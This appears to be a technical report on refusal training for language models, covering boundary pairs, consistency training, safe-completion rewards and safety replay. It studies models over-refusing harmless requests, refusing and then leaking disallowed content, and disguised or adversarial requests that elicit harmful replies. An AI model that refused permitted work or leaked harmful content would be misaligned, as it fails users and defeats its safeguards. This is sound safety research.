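The method sets limits on both sides of the boundary, but the experiment did not use boundary pairs. The safe requests, including those in the helpfulness test, were ordinary Alpaca instructions, so the results provide little evidence about harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The upper limit also restricts only the stock refusal, so a model could satisfy it by declining in other words. A developer could apply the same limits to boundary pairs, but labelling errors would then do more damage. If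 someone wrongly labels the request for a leaflet about property tax as harmful, the weight on that request keeps growing until the model refuses it. The paper's relaxed version lets a request exceed its limit by $u$ with a penalty of $\beta u^2$, which stops a few bad labels from dominating training.

### Training on wording pairs

Consistency training uses pairs in which the decision should stay the same. The simplest version is SFT, in which the model answers the plain request and then learns to give that answer to the reworded one. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, replaced the fixed answer with the model's own current replies. The model in training, called the student, sees the reworded request $\tilde{x}$ and writes a reply $y$. A frozen copy, the teacher, sees the plain request $x$ and scores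 the same reply. The training signal at each token is

$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training lowers the average of $\delta_t$, which reduces the student's probability for tokens where it is much higher than the teacher's. For refusals, Han and colleagues used 100 harmful requests, each with a version that disguised its purpose. On 100 other disguised requests, three untrained models gave harmful replies 32–38% of the time. The new method reduced this to 0–1%, and the SFT version reduced it to 0–4%. On a stronger, adaptive test, the rate stayed near zero with the new method, but the paper gives conflicting figures for the SFT version, so the size of the new method's advantage on that test is unclear.

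The clearest results concern sycophancy, which here means adopting a wrong answer because the user suggested it. The average rate fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with SFT and to 8.1% with the new method. SFT also damaged general abilities more. After refusal training with SFT, the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, fell to single digits on three tests of reasoning and instruction following. However, those SFT runs used a learning rate ten times higher than the new method's, which could explain part of the damage.

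Because the student writes its own replies, this method can train it in contexts that never occur in written refusals. Suppose that, after refusing a disguised leaflet request, the student continues with "However" 30% of the time and the teacher would do so 0.75% of the time. Then $\delta_t$ for "However" is $\log 40 \approx 3.7$, a strong signal against it. But if both then start the leaflet with probability 0.5, $\delta_t$ is zero at that point. The teacher can correct the student only where it would behave better itself, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a teacher that already behaves as desired.

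Wording pairs also don't specify where the boundary should be. The refusal experiment's training data contained only harmful requests, so the models saw no examples of requests they should answer. A developer would have to add wording pairs for allowed requests, such as a plain and an angry version of the question about polling hours.

### Correct sorting, leaking replies

Request pairs train a model to decide which requests to refuse. Like ordinary refusal data, they contain no training target for cases where the model has refused but keeps writing, so the civics assistant could refuse the right request in every pair and still write the leaflet after each refusal.

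The studies' tests differ in whether they would notice such a failure:

| Study | How it scored replies to harmful requests | Would it count a refusal followed by the content as a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| López-Ávila and colleagues, political requests | A classifier labelled each reply as a refusal or not | Not reliably |
| Xue and colleagues | A list of refusal phrases | No |
| Lu and colleagues | A safety classifier judged the reply | Yes, if the classifier caught it |
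| Hounie and colleagues | Refusal phrases and a harmfulness classifier | Only with the classifier |
| Han and colleagues | A judge model scored how harmful the reply was | Yes, if the judge caught it |

The gap is widest in the study with the best boundary data. López-Ávila and colleagues checked for unsafe content with a second classifier, Llama Guard 3, only on the general harm benchmarks. Its elections category covers false information about electoral systems and processes, not persuasion, so it would have been poorly suited to detecting political leaks anyway. The 87.72% refusal rate on harmful halves therefore measures $R$, and the corresponding $V$ is unknown.

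### Whose boundary the pairs teach

Developers also can't learn from pairs where the boundary belongs, because whoever writes the pairs has already decided. In the Qwen3-8B study, the harmful request in one pair is for a compelling argument that Pakistan's army should be permanently disbanded. In another, it is for an argument that the Australian Border Force enforced a refugee policy maliciously. An assistant that follows OpenAI's Model Spec could write both, since both are persuasion for a broad audience. A model trained on the study's pairs should refuse both, and the study's test would count those refusals as correct. López-Ávila and colleagues call the boundary "a normative deployment choice, not objective ground truth".

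The same generator wrote the training pairs and the test pairs, so the drop to 4.16% shows that the model learned the generator's boundary, which may not be where people would draw it. The study had no independent annotators, and its manual inspection tool sampled ten replies per test set by default for the researchers themselves to read. The two pairs that the paper prints also have the toy example's weakness, since both benign halves are questions and both harmful halves are commands.

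Automatically generated pairs can also contain factual errors. In one pair, the benign request is about the aftermath of a 2019 military coup in Pakistan, which never happened. The test checks only whether the model refuses, so a model that invents a history of the coup scores as well as one that corrects the user.

On a political subject, the pair writer's choices can also favour one side. The study's personas included eleven from the radical left and seven from the radical right, but its main tests did not compare refusal rates between the two groups. The developers of the civics assistant could check for this bias by adding another kind of pair, whose second request is for the same manipulative leaflet but in favour of Measure 4. The two requests differ in meaning, but the assistant should refuse both.

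## Avoiding sterile refusals with fuller replies and replay

An assistant can refuse exactly the right requests and still refuse them unhelpfully. When asked for the leaflet about pensioners' homes, the civics assistant might reply only "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." This report calls such a reply a sterile refusal because it gives no reason and none of the help that the policy allows. It raises neither the harmful-response rate nor the over-refusal rate, because the reply contains nothing disallowed and the policy calls for a refusal. A model could therefore score 0% on both without ever offering anyone the arguments about Measure 4.

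The spread of refusals to ordinary requests is a separate fault from sterile refusals. A politer refusal wouldn't help a voter who asks when the polls close. Developers can reduce sterile refusals by writing fuller target replies, but to limit the spread they mainly use replay, which mixes ordinary or earlier examples into new training so that the model keeps its existing behaviour. The two faults are connected because the wording of refusals also affects how far they spread.

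### How recent models refuse

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and had GPT-5.5 classify the replies. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 6% cited the model's rules, 1% claimed inability and 23% gave no reason. Some refusals without a reason still offer help, so at most 23% were sterile. Three older models produced most of the refusals without a reason. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, Llama-3.1-8B in 77% and Llama-3.1-70B in 68%. If all 16 models refused about equally often, the other thirteen gave no reason in about 10% of their refusals on average.

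About 39% of refusals included some safer help, and 55% offered another topic or other assistance without providing it (a reply can do both). The 39% figure is rough because GPT-5.5 agreed with the human label in 83% of the 77 refusals that people checked. The label also doesn't measure how good the help is. All the requests were harmful, so the study can't show how often these models refuse ordinary requests.

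Adding reasons to a sterile refusal can make it moralising. In replies about suicide and self-harm, around 40% of refusals condemned the request, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. Li and colleagues did not test how users react, but they cite earlier user studies in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. A good training target should therefore give a reason based on the content, not the user's character.

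OpenAI and Anthropic models also apologise less when they refuse. Those from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and those from early 2026 did so in 0–4%. An evaluator who searches for "I'm sorry" would therefore miss most refusals by the newest of these models. Across all 16 models in the study, 10% of refusals contained no phrase that directly declined the action.

### Four ways to decline the leaflet

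A developer could pair the leaflet request with any of these targets:

| Target | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | Gives the user nothing and fits every request equally well |
| Reasoned refusal | "I can't write this leaflet, because it would use pensioners' fear of losing their homes to steer their votes." | Can turn into a lecture |
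| Explicit rebuttal | "That leaflet would mislead people. Measure 4 raises the property tax to pay for a bus line. It doesn't let the city take anyone's home." | Has to mention the claim and get the facts right |
| Safe completion | "I can't aim this at pensioners' fears, but here is a summary for all voters", and then the main arguments on both sides | Supplies more content on the disputed subject |

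A rebuttal works only if the request rests on a false claim. The assistant has nothing to rebut in a leaflet that is accurate but exploits its readers' fears. Training on rebuttals could also teach a model to dispute any claim in a request of this kind, so the data should include requests with true claims.

Only the template doesn't depend on what the request is about, and Kim and Kim's experiments, described earlier, showed that this difference also affects over-refusal. Further tests in the same study suggest that much of the damage from stock refusals comes from repeating the same wording. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the same 256 harmful training requests throughout.

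| Replies to harmful requests in training | Harmless XSTest requests fully answered | Harmful MaliciousInstruct requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 4% |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then reasons | 55% | 2% |
| Reasons, with the refusal in the last sentence | 60% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% |

The greeting did nearly as much damage as the fixed refusal, even though it doesn't refuse anything. It appeared only before safety replies in the training data, so the model learned to open with it whenever a request looked harmful, and then give reasons for declining.

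In another test, Kim and Kim added the refusal sentence only to the roughly 51 training replies whose requests contained a chosen word, such as "shoot". Compliance with harmless requests containing that word fell by 6 to 24 percentage points, depending on the word. They conclude that the sentence ties refusal to the word. That is mostly right, but for "money", most of the drop came from having the sentence in the training data at all. The model trained only on reasons answered 60% of the harmless "money" requests. This fell to 42% when the refusal sentence accompanied any of the other four words, and to 36% when it accompanied "money". Each figure is based on only 50 requests.

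Leaving out the refusal sentence may make harmful replies somewhat more likely, because patterns in pre-training text make a reply that starts with "I cannot" likely to end safely. The slight rise in harmful replies in the table fits this. However, on four sets of adversarial requests, the model trained only on reasons complied 20% of the time on average, compared with 21% for the fixed refusal with reasons and 25% for the fixed refusal alone. A developer who wants an explicit refusal could vary its wording or place it after the reason.

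### Natural replies and later training

A model also has to keep refusing after later training. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that models easily learn and easily lose stock refusals, because these refusals are unlikely under the original model and barely depend on the request. They instead propose replies that explain why a particular request is harmful and redirect the user.

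They trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests, varying only the replies to the harmful requests. They then trained each model on another 10,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca. The table shows the harmful-response rate before and after that second stage. Replies that scored 3 or more on a five-point scale counted as harmful.

| Model | Fixed refusals | Ordinary replies from a chat model | Natural safety replies |
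|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Natural replies gave the lowest rates at both stages, but the evidence that they last longer is weaker than the final figures suggest, because those models also started from a better position. One way to allow for this is to compare the share of initial harmless replies that remained. For Qwen, about 50% remained with fixed refusals, 58% with natural replies and 68% with ordinary chat-model replies. For Mistral, the shares were 18%, 33% and 33%, and for Llama 35%, 61% and 50%. Fixed refusals retained the smallest share for all three models, while natural replies clearly beat the chat model's replies only on Llama. In every case, the later training did far more harm than the choice of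 target prevented.

The initial gradients partly explain this. On four harmful requests, the base Llama model had a loss of 6.74 on a fixed refusal and 1.23 on natural replies, and the gradient at its output layer was eight times larger for the fixed refusal. An unrelated fixed sentence produced a gradient of almost the same size as the refusal did. Natural replies require a smaller change to the model, so later training may have less to undo. But they are also longer, and the later words of a long explanation are often easy to predict. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements don't separate the effect of a reply's length from the effect of its connection to the request.

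Natural replies did not reduce over-refusal in this study. On XSTest, the Llama model refused 9.6% of harmless requests after training on natural replies and 9.2% after training on fixed ones. Kim and Kim found a large effect on the same test, but they used four ordinary examples per refusal, where this study used nine, and they counted partial refusals as failures. Zhang and colleagues drew Llama's ordinary and harmful requests from the same collection, so the model could not tell them apart by general style. The better choice of answered examples had probably already prevented most of the spread of refusals to harmless requests, leaving little for better refusals to improve.

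### Whether a longer explanation leaks more

It is reasonable to worry that longer refusals will leak more disallowed content, since they have more places for it to appear. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, refusals averaged 17 words after training on fixed targets and 71 after training on natural ones. If every word carried the same small risk, the longer refusals would leak about four times as often. The risk is surely uneven, though, since a sentence about why the leaflet is unfair is riskier than an offer to list polling places.

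Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate any harmful content in the replies from 1 to 5 for how specific and usable it was. At a threshold of 3, training on natural replies did slightly better than training on fixed refusals, with 20.8% of all 520 replies containing such content compared with 23.5%. At a threshold of 4, natural replies did slightly worse, at 5.2% compared with 4.0%. That difference is about six replies, too few to show that either target is safer.

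None of the 352 refusals from the model trained on natural replies contained usable harmful content at the lower threshold. This is weak evidence against leaks because the rating instructions nearly guarantee it. GPT-4o was told to mark a reply as a refusal if it withheld the harmful content and as engagement if it supplied some, so a reply that declined and then leaked would tend to be marked as engagement and left out of the 352.

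Another problem is that the software stopped each reply after 100 tokens. Since 71 English words take up most of that limit, many natural refusals must have been cut off, and any leak after that point would be missing from the results. A better test would let the replies finish and check each explanation for anything new to the user.

### Rewarding the permitted part of the help

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which it used for GPT-5, aims to make refusals helpful while penalising leaks. During SFT, Yuan and colleagues trained the model to choose between a full answer, high-level guidance that leaves out restricted details, and a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives. Under these categories, the leaflet request calls for a refusal with alternatives, even though the summary for all voters is the permitted part of the help.

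Reinforcement learning then works on replies that the model writes itself. One reward model scores safety, $s$, with larger deductions for more severe violations, and another scores helpfulness, $h$. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

Helpfulness includes good alternatives and a clear explanation, so a refusal can earn a high score. Invented scores for four replies to the leaflet request show how the product works:

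| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with the arguments for all voters | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| The same, with a usable slogan in the explanation | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Refusal followed by the leaflet | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The template and the leaking refusal both score badly, and the slogan scores highest. A mild violation raises the overall score whenever it increases helpfulness by a larger factor than it reduces safety. How often this happens depends on how strictly the safety model scores small leaks.

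As in RLHF, training rarely penalizes leaks that the model rarely writes. The two reward models also take only the request and the final answer as input, so this reward does not penalize a leaflet in the model's reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture and amount of safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT use, safe completion improved safety where the user's intent was unclear and left it about the same for clearly benign or malicious requests. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, a drop they think consists mainly of less severe failures. One would expect such failures if the product reward sometimes gives credit for a mild leak.

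Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain is automatic because the scale gives a hard refusal 1 and a reply with safety education 2. The scale also leaves out unsafe replies. Human reviewers, who judged 2,000 pairs of replies without seeing OpenAI's policy, provide a better check. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found its reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. The share of replies they called clearly unsafe fell by a third.

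For the released models, the severity of failures changed more. On requests related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. However, these models differ in many ways besides safety training. The controlled comparison isolates safety training better, but it changed both the SFT data and the reward, so it can't show how much the product reward contributed.

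### Two kinds of replay

Later training on entirely benign answers can also weaken a model's refusals. Developers can respond by replaying safety examples alongside the new task, and there are two ways to learn from them. Supervised replay uses the ordinary SFT loss on a stored reply. Output matching compares the model's logits with those of a frozen reference model in the same context. With $N$ tokens in the vocabulary, the combined loss is

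$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{replay}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{v}\big(z_v - z_v^{\text{ref}}\big)^2$$

Training averages the last term over the positions in the replayed replies. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives supervised replay, and setting $\beta$ to 0 gives output matching.

The same change to a model can raise the SFT loss far more than the matching loss. Suppose the reference model starts a refusal of the leaflet request with probability 0.90, and new training lowers the logit of that first word by 3 and changes nothing else. The probability falls to 0.31. At that position, the SFT loss rises from 0.11 to 1.17. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the matching loss rises from 0 to only 0.0003, because it averages one large difference with 31,999 zeros. Real updates usually move many logits together, so matching works better than this case suggests, but it still only weakly penalizes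 a change confined to a few logits.

Output matching, like the KL term in the Qwen3-8B study, preserves the reference model's faults, including any leaflets it already writes. Supervised replay instead trains the model towards the stored refusal.

### Five hundred replay examples beside five thousand

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested each kind of replay separately and together. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct first on writing code, then on summarising German news and finally on answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and alongside them the models saw the same 500 replay examples: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 benign requests with answers.

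The table shows averages over three task orders. The harmful-response rates come from 240 HarmBench requests. The over-refusal rates come from 500 harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard and 250 in XSTest.

| Model and training | Harmful-response rate | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
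| With supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% |
| With output matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| Tasks only | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| With supervised replay | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| With output matching | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| With both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

Compared with the original Mistral model, supervised replay lowered the harmful-response rate by 51.1 points and raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard by 53.4 points. Output matching lowered the harmful-response rate by 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. Neither made the model much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming. Supervised replay mostly made it refuse more, while output matching left it mostly unchanged, still answering about half of all harmful requests.

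Task training alone had the opposite effect, most visibly on Llama, whose harmful-response rate rose by 32.5 points while its over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 61.3 points. The task data had made the model less likely to refuse alarming requests in general. Output matching restored both useful and needless refusals.

On Llama, combining output matching with supervised replay gave almost the same harmful-response rate as supervised replay alone and less than half the over-refusal on XSTest. On Mistral, the combination also reduced over-refusal but lost some safety. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado stress that the two effects don't simply add up. Part of the reason is that a rate can't fall below zero. Output matching had already brought Llama's harmful-response rate down to 4.9%, so supervised replay could remove at most 4.9 more points, compared with the 38.3 it could remove from the model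 trained only on tasks.

A developer who checked only task scores would not have noticed any of this, because Mistral's average code scores stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 under every kind of training.

### When replay spreads refusals

Replaying refusals can spread them further, even though replay is meant to stop them from spreading. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's replay set was 70% refusals, and three features of the set may have made the spread worse.

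The 500 replay examples carried more weight in training than their 9% share of the data suggests. The loss averages replay and task tokens separately and, with $\beta$ at 1, gives both averages equal weight. In a batch with ten task examples and one replayed refusal, the refusal counts as much as the ten task examples combined.

Another possible explanation is that the refused and answered requests were worded differently. The harmful requests were plainly worded, while the benign ones had the elaborate wording typical of attempts to get round safeguards. A model could fit this set by refusing plain requests that sound alarming and answering elaborate ones. XSTest consists of plain requests that sound alarming, so this shortcut would produce the kind of over-refusal in the table. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would be easy to try adding plain harmless requests that use the same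 vocabulary as the harmful ones.

The share of refusals matters as well. In two task orders on Mistral, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the 70:30 set with an even split, using both kinds of replay:

| Task order and replay set | Harmful-response rate | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Science, summaries, code, with 70% refusals | 8.3% | 58.8% |
| The same, with 50% refusals | 13.8% | 48.0% |
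| Summaries, code, science, with 70% refusals | 6.7% | 64.6% |
| The same, with 50% refusals | 7.9% | 50.0% |

Training on more answered requests reduced over-refusal, but the rate was still almost four times the original model's 13.0%. No training set contained only answers, so the experiment can't show how well ordinary answers alone would limit the spread of refusals. Such a set would probably have left Mistral unsafe anyway, since the original model's harmful-response rate was 52.1%.

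Other limits apply to the whole study. Automated judges assigned all the labels, and nobody checked their errors by hand. Both main models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, the harmful requests were fixed in advance, and all the replay examples came from one source. Three random seeds for one task order gave similar results, as did one run of Gemma-2-9B, where supervised replay raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard from 79.0% to 91.6% and output matching raised it to 82.4%.

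### How many refusals to use

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), an early study of open models, reported that training on a small set of carefully designed safety examples made models much safer, but training on too many made them refuse harmless requests. Using a small set is still good general advice, but the paper doesn't give a number that carries over to other training recipes.

*Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) added between 100 and 1,000 of these safety examples to Alpaca and measured how often attacks succeeded:

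| Safety examples | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| 100 | 69.6% |
| 300 | 73.3% |
| 500 | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | 60.0% |

Using ten times as many refusal examples reduced the attack success rate by less than ten percentage points. The percentages match counts out of 45 or 46 attempts, and if the test was that small, the difference is four or five attempts. The table is therefore weak evidence about how many refusal examples to use, though it suggests that adding more is an inefficient defence against adversarial wording.

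The same paper proposes losses that need only 100 toxic requests. As training continued, models trained with them became safer but also refused more harmless requests. Even a small number of refusals can have a large effect, depending on how much weight each one has in the loss and how long training continues, so developers who tune only the number may miss the most important setting.

### Why a model's own replies cause less drift

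Drift from the reference model means changes in behaviour that the new training didn't need. Who wrote the replies affects how much of it occurs. If the replies come from the model itself, with no filtering, the average SFT gradient at the start of training is zero:

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

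When a model is fine-tuned on replies sampled from itself, each reply pulls the model towards that reply, but the pulls cancel on average. They have a net effect only after other training has moved the model, and then they pull it back, so these replies are well suited to replaying ordinary answers. Replies by another author pull the model from the first step, even if the decisions are the same, because the wording differs.

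To change a decision, a developer has to filter. Suppose the model already declines the leaflet request acceptably with total probability $a$, and training uses only those replies. If the targets keep the model's own relative frequencies among acceptable replies, their distance from the original model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{accepted replies} \parallel p_{\text{ref}}) = -\log a$$

No other set of acceptable targets can have a smaller distance by this measure. The distance is 0.69 when $a$ is 0.5, and 6.9 for a fixed template that the model would write with probability 0.001. Both kinds of target teach the model to refuse every time, but the template also teaches it not to refuse in any other way.

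Distance on the training requests doesn't determine what happens on other requests, so this gives a reason to expect less drift but doesn't prove it. Several results are consistent with that expectation. In the Qwen3-8B study of political requests, replacing external benign replies with the model's own reduced over-refusal, and the recovery training by Qi and colleagues also used the original model's replies to ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to DPO, choosing both replies in each pair from 50 the model had written. After further training on ordinary data, three models gave harmful replies 2.4 to 4.1 points less often than when trained on an existing set of pairs. The selection also favoured more helpful replies, so this small gain may have another cause.

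Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's replay set included a harmful request only if the original model had already refused it, and a benign one only if the model had already answered it. The model's decisions on these requests were therefore correct before training began. But the supervised targets came from an external dataset, and the researchers kept the model's own replies only as a record. Training on those replies instead would show how much of the 53.4-point rise in over-refusal came from the external wording.

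Training on a model's own replies also preserves its faults. If the civics assistant already answers the leaflet request with "I can't help with that", filtering for safe replies will keep that sentence, and training will make it more common. To get a better refusal with little drift, a developer would need to sample many replies and keep those that decline and give the voter something useful. If the model never writes such a reply, someone else has to write the first examples.
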